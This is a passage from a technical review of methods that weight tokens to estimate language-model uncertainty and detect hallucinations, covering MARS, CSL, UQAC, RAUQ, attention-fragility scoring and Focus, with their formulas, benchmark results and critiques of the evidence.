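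MARS weights tokens very differently from TokenSAR because it uses a softmax. TokenSAR divides each raw relevance by the total, which preserves the ratios between tokens. A softmax depends on the differences between tokens, and a temperature of 0.01 magnifies them. A token whose raw importance is 0.01 higher than another's gets 2.7 times its share, and one that is 0.1 higher gets about 22,000 times its share.

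Such a sharp rule works well when one phrase holds the whole answer. Suppose someone asks when and where two countries signed a treaty, and the raw importances are 0.95 for the city and 0.90 for the year, each a single token. The city then gets about 148 times as much weight as the year, although the answer needs both. Repetition causes a different problem. If an answer states the key fact twice, deleting either mention leaves the other in place, so neither looks important.

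The order of steps 4 and 5 also matters. If a six-token name has an importance of 0.90 and a one-token phrase has an importance of 0.20, division gives each token of the name 0.15, and the softmax then assigns about 96% of the total to the less important phrase. The published pseudocode divides first, but the weights Bakman and colleagues print for their examples don't show this effect, which suggests that in practice the softmax compares whole phrases.

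Step 6 limits how far any of this can go. Putting the weights into the score gives

U = ½ s̄ + ½ Σ uᵢ sᵢ

so MARS is the average of the mean surprisal and a fully relevance-weighted score. By the covariance identity, it moves exactly half as far from the mean surprisal as the shares u would move it alone. No token's weight can fall below 1/(2L), half of what it would have under equal weights.

For example, if we use the earlier relevance weights from the invented replies about the capital of Australia as the shares, u is 0.05 for each of the first three words and 0.85 for the city. With four tokens, the final weights are 0.15 for each of the first three words and 0.55 for the city.

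| Reply | Equal weights | Relevance weights alone | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Sydney (wrong) | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

MARS still gives the wrong reply a higher uncertainty score, but the gap shrinks from 0.68 to 0.16. However, a badly chosen u also distorts the score less. Bakman and colleagues say they use the mixture to account for both length and meaning, and they don't report testing other proportions.

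When the answer is a single phrase, the MARS score is just the mean surprisal. If a model replies only "Sinclair Lewis", each token gets the same share of the phrase's importance, so the weights are equal. The earlier limit on one-token answers therefore also applies to many short names and dates.

### The Burj Khalifa example

To compare MARS with TokenSAR, Bakman and colleagues chose a wordy reply to the question "What is the tallest building in the world?" The reply names the Burj Khalifa, describes it soaring over Dubai, repeats the question and ends by praising modern engineering and architecture. They print the weights from both methods, which the table groups by phrase. Its last column adds the equal half from step 6, based on the 38 tokens in the printed TokenSAR list.

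| Part of the answer | Tokens | Equal weights | TokenSAR | MARS importance (u) | MARS final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Burj Khalifa | 6 | 0.158 | 0.155 | 0.843 | 0.500 |
| the tallest building | 4 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.057 |
| modern engineering and architecture | 4 | 0.105 | 0.193 | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| All other tokens | 24 | 0.632 | 0.561 | 0.140 | 0.386 |

TokenSAR gives the name almost exactly the share it would have under equal weights. Its two largest weights go to "engineering" and "modern". Those words add information found nowhere else in the text, so deleting them changes the general meaning more than deleting a fragment of the name. MARS puts 84% of the importance on the name, and the name's final weight is still about three times its equal share.

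This is a single answer, which MARS's designers chose to show the method's advantage. It is also much longer and more ornate than the answers in their experiments. The example clearly shows the difference between the two judges, but it includes no token probabilities, so it can't show which method would give the better uncertainty score.

*Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by largely the same group as the MARS paper, gives another example about the same building. A model writes that the tallest building "might be" the Burj Khalifa, and it may give high probabilities to both "might" and the name. Every weighted average of the surprisals is then low, even though "might" expresses doubt. MARS can change how much a token's probability counts, but it cannot use the meaning of a hedging word.

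### One model pass instead of many

Using one model to find the phrases and then running BEM once per phrase would make MARS slow. Bakman and colleagues therefore trained a single model to imitate the whole procedure. They started from BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, and replaced its last layer with two small output layers. One marks whether a token begins or continues a phrase, and the other predicts the token's importance. The model produces both outputs in a single pass over the question and answer.

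The training data contained 69,192 questions from the TriviaQA training set and all 87,925 from the training set of Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Four language models of about 7 billion parameters answered them. Flair supplied the phrase boundaries and BEM the importance labels, so nobody had to mark tokens by hand. Labelling took about 200 GPU-hours, and training took 7.

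The finished model concentrates most of the importance on very few words. It assigns 0.994 to "Tokyo" in "Tokyo is the capital city of Japan" and 0.956 to "Mars" in "It is Mars". Bakman and colleagues estimate that it adds about 1.5% to the computation and memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter language model, and 0.8% for a 13-billion-parameter model.

The paper reports similar losses on training and validation data, which suggests that the small model did not merely memorize its training answers. It does not report how closely the small model's weights match those BEM produces from real deletions. The main experiments use the small model, so if the weights differ, the deletion procedure itself could perform better or worse than the reported results.

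*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) obtains weights of this kind without deletion, using an encoder trained to place correct and incorrect answers apart. The encoder represents each token as a vector, and longer vectors have more influence on where it places the whole answer. Each token's weight is its vector's length divided by the sum of all the vectors' lengths. The method applies these weights to the entropy of the language model's predictions at each position, whereas MARS weights the surprisal of the token actually written. The weights require no importance labels or extra training.

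### Gains on three sets of questions

Bakman and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, its chat version, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. They used 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, 3,610 from Natural Questions and 6,642 from a set they call WebQA. For WebQA they cite a dataset of questions about text and images, but the sample questions are short factual ones, such as where the writer Saki lived. Yaldiz and colleagues use the same label for Web Questions, an older text-only collection.

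Each model wrote its most likely answer, and GPT-3.5-turbo marked it right or wrong. The first score in the table, which the paper calls confidence, uses only that answer. Entropy and semantic entropy use five sampled answers. The numbers are AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Questions | Score | Equal weights | MARS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Confidence | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.049 |
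| TriviaQA | Entropy | 0.701 | 0.752 | 0.051 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.013 |
| Natural Questions | Confidence | 0.673 | 0.696 | 0.024 |
| Natural Questions | Entropy | 0.664 | 0.691 | 0.027 |
| Natural Questions | Semantic entropy | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.005 |
| Web Questions | Confidence | 0.647 | 0.660 | 0.013 |
| Web Questions | Entropy | 0.640 | 0.657 | 0.017 |
| Web Questions | Semantic entropy | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.004 |

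MARS beats equal weights in all 45 combinations of model, dataset and score. The largest gains are 5.8 AUROC points for confidence, 6.24 for entropy and 1.51 for semantic entropy, all on TriviaQA. MARS still helps when the sampling temperature changes, and its advantage is clearer when the scores use fewer samples.

Weighting tokens by relevance improves semantic entropy only slightly, probably because grouping answers by meaning already removes part of the effect of filler.

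Semantic entropy with equal weights scores higher than MARS-weighted confidence for every model on every dataset, by 3.3 points on average. These results support a weaker version of Bakman and colleagues' claim that MARS makes scores that take less computation competitive with ordinary semantic entropy. MARS closes a little under half of the original gap without sampling further answers or comparing them in pairs, so it is still useful when only one answer per question can be generated.

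The experiments compare MARS only with length-normalized scores. They omit TokenSAR and the probability of the whole answer without length normalization, which beats the length-normalized score in some settings. The paper compares MARS directly with TokenSAR only in the Burj Khalifa weights and in an estimate of how much computation each method needs, though Yaldiz and colleagues later tested the two side by side. MARS has remained in use. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025) include it in *TruthTorchLM*, a software library for predicting whether a model's output is true, and Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply it to the open OLMo 2 models in *LUMOS*.

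### Test conditions that may favor MARS

The prompt in these experiments encourages answers whose scores MARS can improve. It begins with two worked examples, about the capital of Australia and the painter of "Starry Night", and each gives the answer in a full sentence that repeats the question. Models that follow this pattern produce several words of filler around one key phrase. A prompt that asked for the name alone would produce many one-phrase answers, whose scores MARS leaves unchanged. The gains therefore apply to sentence-length answers and should be smaller for systems that request bare answers.

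Bakman and colleagues ran each experiment only once, citing the computation required. This is a minor problem for confidence, since a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer each time. But entropy and semantic entropy depend on which answers the model happens to sample. On Natural Questions and Web Questions, the gains for semantic entropy range from 0.16 to 0.83 points. Their consistent direction across models makes pure chance unlikely, but without repeated runs or error bars, it's hard to know how much of each gain would remain.

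The importance model was also tested mostly on the kinds of questions and answers it was trained on. Two of the three test sets come from the same collections as its training questions, and four of the five tested language models supplied its training answers. Its weights may therefore be less accurate for unfamiliar questions and styles of reply. The correct answers did not leak into the weights, because the test questions come from separate validation sets and the importance labels contain no information about whether an answer was right.

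Web Questions was absent from training and shows the smallest gains, which suggests that the importance model helps less on unfamiliar questions. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the confidence gain on Natural Questions is only half of that on TriviaQA, although both supplied training questions. Llama-2-13B supplied no training answers, yet its confidence gain of 5.8 points on TriviaQA is the largest of the five, so the importance model evidently carries over to a larger model from a familiar family. A model that phrases answers very differently would be a harder test.

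### Phrases and the tokens inside them

Bakman and colleagues ran two further experiments on TriviaQA to examine the use of phrases. In one, they calculated importance for single tokens instead. In the other, they kept the phrases but gave all of a phrase's importance to either its most or its least uncertain token. The table shows AUROCs for confidence and entropy.

| Weights | Llama-2-7B, confidence | Llama-2-7B, entropy | Mistral-7B, confidence | Mistral-7B, entropy |
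|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, without MARS | 0.702 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.726 |
| MARS, single tokens | 0.725 | 0.745 | 0.753 | 0.776 |
| MARS, phrase shared equally | 0.751 | 0.759 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| MARS, most uncertain token | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.777 | 0.792 |
| MARS, least uncertain token | 0.699 | 0.706 | 0.722 | 0.728 |

Single-token weights beat equal weights, so the choice of judge helps even without phrases. Moving from tokens to phrases accounts for about half of the total gain for confidence. For entropy, it accounts for roughly a quarter on Llama-2-7B and a sixth on Mistral-7B. Semantic entropy changes less, rising from 0.816 to 0.822 on Llama-2-7B and from 0.833 to 0.836 on Mistral-7B.

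Giving all the importance to the least uncertain token removes the benefit for confidence. Bakman and colleagues argue that this happens because the later pieces of a word, such as "speare" after "Shake", are easy to predict whether or not the answer is right.

Giving all of a phrase's weight to its most uncertain token works about as well as splitting it equally for confidence, and better for entropy, by 1.2 points on Llama-2-7B and 0.7 on Mistral-7B. This variant uses the tokens' surprisals as well as relevance to assign the weight. The gain suggests that relevance is most useful for finding the phrase, and that token probabilities can indicate which token in it to count. Bakman and colleagues still used the equal split for their main results.

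### Medical questions

With help from two doctors, Bakman and colleagues also selected 415 MedMCQA questions that have an objective answer even without the multiple-choice options. A version of Llama-2-7B-chat adapted to medicine answered them, and GPT-4 graded the answers. MARS raised the AUROC from 0.6241 to 0.6289 for confidence, from 0.5958 to 0.6033 for entropy, and from 0.6289 to 0.6448 for semantic entropy.

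All three scores remain well below those on TriviaQA. Bakman and colleagues suggest that general-knowledge questions usually need one direct sentence, while medical questions need explanations of several sentences. These longer answers may contain several important phrases, so they are a poor fit for BEM, which was trained on short answers, and for a softmax that strongly favors one phrase.

The sample of 415 questions is also too small to confirm gains of this size. If about half the answers were right, an AUROC near 0.62 would have a standard error of about 0.027. Comparing two scores on the same questions cancels some of that noise, but the paper gives no error estimate for the differences, and the gain for confidence is only 0.005.

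## Using the model's own attention as the weight

TokenSAR and MARS each use a second model to judge relevance. CSL takes its weights from the language model that wrote the answer.

Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the position a language model is processing. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel. At each position, a head compares that position's query vector with a key vector for every token so far. A softmax turns the results into attention weights that sum to 1, and the head combines information from the tokens in those proportions. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads and LLaMA-2-13B has 1,600. Heads differ in function, and Lin and colleagues suspect that many handle grammar rather than the content of an answer.

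### How CSL computes a score

CSL shows the model its own answer and reads where the model attends while checking it:

1. Let the model answer the question, and keep the surprisal of each token.
2. Put the question, any supporting passage and the answer into a new prompt. The prompt asks whether the answer is correct, tells the model to focus on the answer, and requests Y or N.
3. Run the model over this prompt once and ignore its verdict.
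4. At the last position, just before the verdict, read the attention aᵢ to each answer token.
5. Divide by the sum: wᵢ = aᵢ / Σ aⱼ.
6. Multiply each weight by the token's original surprisal and add: U = Σ wᵢ sᵢ.

The prompt contains four worked examples. In one, "Harry practices witchcraft" fails as a reply to "How old is Harry?" because it gives no age. In another, a reply passes despite its grammar mistakes. The examples steer the model toward content rather than wording.

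The second pass affects only the weights, because the surprisals come from the original answer. Step 5 also removes the effect of attention to the instructions and examples. But if a head gives the answer almost no attention, the division in that step magnifies tiny differences in attention between the answer's tokens.

Ignoring the verdict may lose little, since models of this size often judge their own answers badly. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, P(true), an older method that asks a model whether its answer is true, had an AUROC of only 0.548, compared with 0.767 for CSL. The two methods use different prompts, so the gap doesn't show that attention beats the verdict under the same prompt. Lin and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the verdict from CSL's own prompt, although it would take no extra computation.

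A variant called CSL-Next omits the checking prompt, since a model may attend to the important words of its answer without one. It uses the model's attention when the answer is finished and the model is about to produce the next token.

### Choosing ten heads

CSL averages the attention of only ten heads. To choose them, Lin and colleagues compute the score from each head's attention alone, measure its AUROC on 1,000 questions with answers marked right or wrong, and keep the ten heads with the highest AUROC. The method needs these labels, but it doesn't train a network.

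Heads that perform well tend to keep doing so on new questions from the same dataset. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the ranking of heads on the 1,000 selection questions correlated above 0.97 with their ranking on the test questions. But with 1,000 answers, half of them right, an AUROC of 0.75 still has a standard error of about 0.015, so the top head may rank first partly by luck. Averaging ten heads reduces the effect of that luck.

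The experiment on the number of heads supports this choice. A single head beats equal weights, and performance peaks at around ten heads. With all heads averaged, CSL still beats equal weights, but CSL-Next does significantly worse than equal weights. The checking prompt seems to make attention more useful across the whole model, whereas CSL-Next depends on finding the right heads. Averaging all heads also lets CSL work without labels, though the gain is smaller.

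### One sentence as the answer to three questions

The weights should depend on what the question asks. To illustrate, Lin and colleagues use a sentence that gives the date of the first Moon landing, names Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, and states what they did. They present it as the answer to a "when" question, a "who" question and a "what" question. They measure how much more attention the date gets under the "when" question than on average under the other two. They make the same comparison for the names under the "who" question and the event under the "what" question.

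Suppose, with invented numbers, that the date, the names and the event each count as one token, with surprisals of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If the relevant part has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, the score is 0.78 for "when", 0.38 for "who" and 0.34 for "what". Equal weights give 0.50 each time. (In practice, the surprisals would also change with the question.)

In Mistral-7B, attention to the relevant part rises significantly in all three cases, with p-values of at most 9 × 10⁻⁹⁰. The test treats the 1,024 heads as separate observations, but they all process the same sentence in the same model. These small p-values therefore show that the shift is widespread among heads, but not how reliably it occurs in other sentences.

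### Results on three datasets

Lin and colleagues tested three models on TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions, using 1,000 questions to choose heads and the rest for testing. They repeated this with ten random splits. The table gives the average AUROCs.

| Questions | Model | Whole-answer probability | Length-normalized score | CSL | CSL-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-2-13B | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.897 | 0.896 |
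| TriviaQA | Gemma-7B | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.894 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| CoQA | LLaMA-2-13B | 0.695 | 0.726 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| CoQA | Gemma-7B | 0.708 | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.736 |
| CoQA | Mistral-7B | 0.690 | 0.706 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA-2-13B | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.737 | 0.735 |
| Natural Questions | Gemma-7B | 0.721 | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
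| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.767 | 0.757 |

CSL beats both unweighted scores and TokenSAR in all nine pairings. Its average lead over the length-normalized score is 4.0 points on Natural Questions, 1.9 on TriviaQA and 1.1 on CoQA. The largest gain is with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, where CSL gets 76.65 on a 100-point scale, compared with 71.06 for the length-normalized score. In the same test, the paper's figures for accuracy after rejection imply a PRR of 0.57 for CSL and 0.49 for the length-normalized score.

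Unlike the unweighted scores, CSL uses labels. But using the same labels to decide when to divide by length would still score 2.2 points below CSL on average. This is a stronger result than beating the length-normalized score alone.

Answer length may explain some of the difference between datasets, because weighting can have more effect on a longer answer. The TriviaQA prompt shows the model a one-word answer, "House", while some of the examples in the Natural Questions prompt run to several words. The MARS experiments encouraged full sentences, but neither of these prompts does, so CSL had less filler to down-weight.

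The published error margins come from different splits of the same questions, so they show how much the results depend on the choice of selection questions, but not how much they would vary with new questions. This limitation matters most on CoQA, where the models got about 92% of the answers right. The test sets contain only 500 to 600 wrong answers, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, roughly the size of CSL's gain. Comparing two scores on the same answers cancels some of this noise, but the CoQA gains are still less certain than those on Natural Questions.

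CSL also improves semantic entropy, but the gain is smaller, as it was with MARS. Replacing length-normalized probabilities with CSL adds an average of 2.2 points on Natural Questions, 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.4 on CoQA. CSL with a single answer beats ordinary length-normalized semantic entropy in three of the nine pairings, which single-answer MARS never did in its own tests.

Methods that sample several answers do better when the samples are more varied. Lin and colleagues compare CSL with Deg, which measures how well an answer agrees with five further samples. CSL outperforms Deg in every case at a sampling temperature of 0.5. At 1.0, Deg does better with all three models on CoQA and with LLaMA-2-13B on Natural Questions. Deg requires five extra answers and many comparisons between them, while CSL requires one extra pass over a prompt.

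### Whether attention shows relevance

If the chosen heads find the words that answer a question, they should also work on a different dataset. Lin and colleagues chose heads on CoQA and used them on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. CSL still beat the length-normalized score on average with every model, by 0.9 points on TriviaQA and 1.5 on Natural Questions. These gains are about half the original on TriviaQA and less than half on Natural Questions. CSL-Next did worse than equal weights in three of the six tests.

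The transferred gains are also much noisier. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the gain is 1.65 points and the standard deviation across splits is 3.32, so some sets of heads probably did worse than equal weights. Besides the change of dataset, the small number of errors in CoQA may be a cause. At 92% accuracy, 1,000 CoQA questions include only about 80 wrong answers, which gives a poor estimate of which heads are best. Choosing heads on a dataset with more errors would help distinguish these two causes.

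As further evidence, Lin and colleagues report that the weights from CSL and CSL-Next are almost always positively correlated, often with a correlation close to 1, even though the two methods use quite different prompts. But both methods use the same labels to choose attention heads, and both take attention from shortly after the answer. A shared bias, such as favoring the last few words, could also produce the agreement.

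The paper acknowledges that the weights are sometimes hard to interpret and that the chosen heads don't always give more weight to the words a person would consider important. This is unsurprising, because a head can be chosen for any attention pattern that predicts errors. For example, a head could predict errors well just by giving more weight to the first piece of each name than to the more predictable later pieces.

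The Armstrong example and the transfer results suggest that CSL's weights partly reflect relevance. A direct test would be to have people mark the words that answer each question, then measure how much weight those words get. Someone who only wants to rank answers on one dataset doesn't need this test, but it matters more for a new dataset without labels, where the only reason to trust the weights is that they are higher for relevant words.

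The weight can also come from the attention a token receives from later tokens in the same answer. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) reasoned that an uncertain token matters more if later tokens attend to it, since an early mistake can spread through the code. They multiplied each token's uncertainty by 1 plus the attention it received from later tokens, selected the tokens with the highest results and averaged their probabilities. Across three code-revision tasks and 14 models, this did worse than taking the lowest token probability in the answer. The minimum suits code especially well because one wrong token can break a program. Attention may still help in ordinary answers, but the result shows that attention weights need comparing with simple rules that also focus on a few tokens.

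### Tracing attention back through a reasoning trace

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often in hundreds of tokens. Attention from one final position may miss the earlier steps on which the answer depends. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, raise this objection to CSL and also consider its 1,000 labelled questions impractical. Their method, UQAC, starts from the final answer and works backward:

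1. For each answer token, take the attention weights from the step that produced it.
2. Reduce the weights on the ten most recent tokens, because models attend to nearby text whatever its meaning. The nearest token keeps about 17% of its weight. Set the weight on the first token of the prompt to zero, since some models give it a great deal of attention for no semantic reason.
3. Choose the 16 heads with the lowest attention entropy, meaning those that concentrate on the fewest tokens. At each earlier token, keep the highest weight from any of these heads.
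4. Add up the weights from all the answer tokens and select up to three reasoning tokens with the highest totals, leaving out common function words.
5. Repeat from the selected tokens until no new reasoning tokens appear.

The selected tokens form the attention chain. A filter then keeps at most ten of them, the ones whose internal representations are most similar to those of the answer tokens. The confidence score is the product of the probabilities of the remaining chain tokens and the answer tokens. Another version adds the probability of reaching the same answer when one chain token is replaced with a plausible alternative.

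In the general formula, this gives each selected token a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The weights no longer sum to 1, so the number of selected tokens affects the score. If every token has a probability of 0.95, ten tokens give a confidence of 0.60 and twenty give 0.36.

Li and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and BBH (a mixed set of reasoning tasks). They mainly report expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better, and in a well-calibrated model, answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. Each cell gives AUROC followed by calibration error.

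| Score | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | 0.667 / 0.500 | 0.790 / 0.500 | 0.636 / 0.453 |
| Mean probability of the answer tokens | 0.609 / 0.494 | 0.742 / 0.481 | 0.650 / 0.446 |
| Attention chain, unfiltered | 0.584 / 0.374 | 0.686 / 0.428 | 0.646 / 0.234 |
| Attention chain, filtered | 0.607 / 0.280 | 0.680 / 0.216 | 0.651 / 0.221 |
| Filtered chain with alternatives | 0.613 / 0.336 | 0.695 / 0.258 | 0.667 / 0.242 |

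The chain greatly improves calibration but not ranking. On both mathematics sets, the whole-response probability has a higher AUROC than any version of the chain. Wrong solutions tend to be longer on these sets, and the whole-response probability falls with length because it isn't divided by length.

Attention seems to help in choosing tokens. When Li and colleagues applied the similarity filter to the whole response without first tracing attention, AUROC fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points, averaged over three small models.

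The calibration gains are harder to attribute to relevance weighting. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so scoring every answer near zero gives a calibration error of about 0.50. Scoring every answer 0.5 gives no calibration error, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). Anything that moves extreme scores toward the middle will therefore reduce calibration error.

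Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Probability is Not Enough* that the number of selected tokens accounts for much of the improvement. They kept UQAC's selected tokens but replaced each token's probability with the mean probability over that response. This lowered the average calibration error from 0.308 to 0.236 across eight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and four sets of mathematics problems. In a pilot test on Qwen2.5 models, replacing the probabilities with a single constant for all responses also generally improved calibration, even though the score then depended only on how many tokens attention had selected. These tests measured calibration, so the probabilities may still be useful for ranking answers.

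### Low attention as a sign of error

CSL and UQAC use attention to select which token probabilities should count. RAUQ uses attention as evidence that a token is wrong. It first appeared in 2025 and is described in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026).

Certain heads usually attend strongly to the token just before the current one, and this attention tends to be weaker in wrong answers. In one example, Llama-3.1 8B's reply has Henry VIII holding a falcon in a portrait, when he is holding gloves and a dagger. One head attends strongly to the previous token throughout the reply, except at "falcon", where its attention is much weaker. UQAC reduces attention to the nearest tokens because it indicates little about relevance, so it discounts the attention that the other method relies on.

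In each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average attention to the previous token in the answer at hand. This requires no labels. It then computes a confidence cᵢ for each token:

c₁ = p₁, and cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁ for later tokens

Here aᵢ is the chosen head's attention to the previous token, and α sets the balance between probability and attention. The formula carries low confidence forward from one token to the next, as Focus also does. RAUQ averages −ln cᵢ over all tokens with equal weights in each layer, then takes the highest average from the middle third of the layers.

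Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9, the previous token has a confidence of 0.8 and α is 0.2. If the attention to the previous token is 0.9, the new confidence is 0.76 and −ln cᵢ is 0.28. If the attention is 0.2, the confidence falls to 0.31 and −ln cᵢ rises to 1.18. The token's surprisal is only 0.11 in both cases. RAUQ's score can exceed the largest surprisal in an answer, which a relevance-weighted average cannot, so RAUQ could in principle catch an error to which the model gave a high probability. It cannot help with a one-token answer, because c₁ is just the token's probability.

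Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on question answering, summarization and translation. Over four base models, its average AUROC was 0.716, slightly above the 0.710 for perplexity, and it added 0.3% to the running time. On two instruction-tuned models, its average PRR was 0.379, compared with 0.365 for mean token entropy, which averages the spread of the model's predictions at each step. For those models, α is 0.9 and entropy replaces token probability in the formula, so attention has a smaller role.

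For Llama-3.1 8B, removing attention from the formula lowered the average PRR over twelve datasets from 0.413 to 0.330, while removing only the step that carries confidence forward lowered it to 0.388. Versions that used attention relative to its average earlier in the answer reached at most 0.366, so the overall level of attention seems more useful than a sudden drop like the one at "falcon". Many of the errors RAUQ missed were common misconceptions, which a model can state without any sign of uncertainty.

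### Switching heads off

Another way to use attention is to disrupt it and see how much the prediction changes. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) keep the answer fixed and rescore it 40 times, each time randomly switching off about 15% of the heads in one layer, roughly 60% of the way through the model. The prediction for a token may change a great deal if it depends on one or two heads, but should hardly change if many heads carry the information behind it.

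They measure the disagreement at each token by mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/S) Σ H(p⁽ˢ⁾)

Here S is the number of runs. Some disagreement between runs is only about wording, such as when one favors "sleep" and another "sleeping". The method therefore multiplies MI by 1 − A, where A is the similarity of the favored tokens, measured with the model's own output vectors. For example, if two runs each assign probability 1 to a different token, MI is 0.69. The score is then 0.14 if the tokens have a similarity of 0.8, and 0.62 if they have a similarity of 0.1.

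This discount addresses the "Britain" or "UK" problem, which relevance weights can make worse. Uncertainty between the two names adds little to the score if the model represents them as similar. But the final score averages all tokens equally, so stable filler words can still dilute the disagreement at the word that matters.

On CoQA, the discount raised PRR by 0.04 to 0.06 for all four models tested. The discounted score, which needs only one generated answer, matched or beat ten-sample semantic entropy in ten of the twelve tests where the answer came from a supplied passage. However, the 40 partial passes take considerable time. For Qwen3-4B, the whole procedure was faster than semantic entropy on CoQA (6.35 seconds per question compared with 8.73) but slower on SQuAD (2.48 compared with 2.16).

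Kim and colleagues expected the method to work less well when a model answers from memory, because attention then has no passage to draw the answer from. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, the discounted score did not beat the plain probability of the answer with any model. They also tested SQuAD with and without its passages. The method's PRR was 0.034 below the plain probability's when the passages were included and 0.054 below when they were removed. Only the second gap was statistically significant, but the two gaps are close and their confidence intervals overlap, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the method works less well without a passage.

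The benefit is clearest among answers that already look certain. On bAbI, a set of simple invented stories, Kim and colleagues took the half of the answers with the highest probability, of which 16.0% were wrong. Discarding the more fragile half of these cut the error rate to 5.6%, while discarding the higher-entropy half cut it to 9.2%. On CoQA, the error rate fell from 13.6% to 7.2% with fragility and to 10.8% with entropy. On TriviaQA, entropy did slightly better.

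The same experiments provide an independent test of RAUQ. Its entropy version usually beat its probability version, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that entropy, rather than attention, makes RAUQ competitive. But both versions use attention, so comparing them can't show whether attention helps. Mean token entropy is a better baseline because it uses no attention. RAUQ's entropy version had a higher PRR than this baseline in 11 of 16 tests, including all eight on CoQA and SQuAD, but never on bAbI. Together, using attention and carrying confidence forward seem to help on only some kinds of questions.

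## Selecting tokens by word type and rarity

A grammar tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb, name and so on, can pick out the words likely to carry facts without deleting any text or reading the model's attention. In *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built their method, Focus, around this kind of filter. They reasoned that people check facts mainly by looking at keywords, and they cited earlier studies in which models invented named entities more often than other words.

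Focus uses one model to score text that another model wrote. Zhang and colleagues wanted to check passages by GPT-3, but its interface returned only the five highest probabilities at each position. They therefore ran the passages through an open model and recorded the probability it gave to each token. They assume that a strong enough scoring model will give false statements a low probability, because such statements conflict with what it learned in training.

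### How Focus computes a score

1. Run the tagger spaCy over the text. The keywords are named entities of 18 types, such as people, places and dates, plus all other nouns.
2. Write the type before each named entity, so that "1992" becomes "DATE 1992", and let the scoring model read the result. Keep only candidate tokens with a probability above 0.01.
3. Multiply each token's probability by its inverse document frequency (IDF), which is higher for tokens found in fewer documents. Rescale the results to sum to 1.
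4. Give each token a score hᵢ that combines its surprisal with the spread of the model's predictions.
5. Add to each keyword's score a share of the scores of earlier keywords.
6. Average the results over the keywords.

In the general formula, each keyword has a weight of 1 divided by the number of keywords, and every other token has a weight of 0.

The type labels in step 2 reduce uncertainty about what kind of fact comes next. After "Caquatto was born in", a model might assign probability to both towns and years, so "1992" gets a low probability even if the year is right. With the label DATE, the three most likely tokens all relate to dates, and the probability of "West", the start of a town's name, falls to 0.03.

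Rarity corrects the probabilities and has no direct effect on the weights. If p̃ is the probability after step 2, then

p̂(t) = p̃(t) idf(t) / Σ p̃(v) idf(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a probability of 0.8 and an IDF of 0.5, while "Coral" has 0.2 and 6. The corrected probability of "Coral" is 0.75, and its surprisal falls from 1.61 to 0.29. Zhang and colleagues make this correction because language models tend to give rare tokens too little probability.

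The token score in step 4 is

hᵢ = sᵢ + 2^Hᵢ, with Hᵢ = −Σ p̂ᵢ(v) log₂ p̂ᵢ(v)

The second term, which the paper calls entropy, is actually 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which amounts to the number of equally likely options. If the model assigns equal probability to eight tokens, this term is 8 and the surprisal is 2.08. The larger term is the same whichever of the eight tokens the text contains, so at such positions hᵢ mostly measures how many continuations are possible.

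Step 5 is for errors that a text repeats. One passage states twice that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Olympics, which is false. The second "2012" has a much higher probability than the first, because the model has already read the claim once. Focus therefore passes uncertainty forward:

ĥᵢ = hᵢ + γ Σ aᵢⱼ ĥⱼ

The sum runs over earlier keywords. The weight aᵢⱼ is the highest attention from keyword i to keyword j across all heads in the model, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The constant γ is 0.9 in the main experiments.

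This addition can be very large. If every keyword has an hᵢ of 2, the first keeps a score of 2, the second gets 3.8, and later ones approach 20. A keyword late in a passage can therefore score almost ten times as high as the first, even when the model is equally unsure of both. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence repeats an earlier claim with a different year, and this step raises its score from 1.36 to 53.53.

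### How much the keyword filter helped

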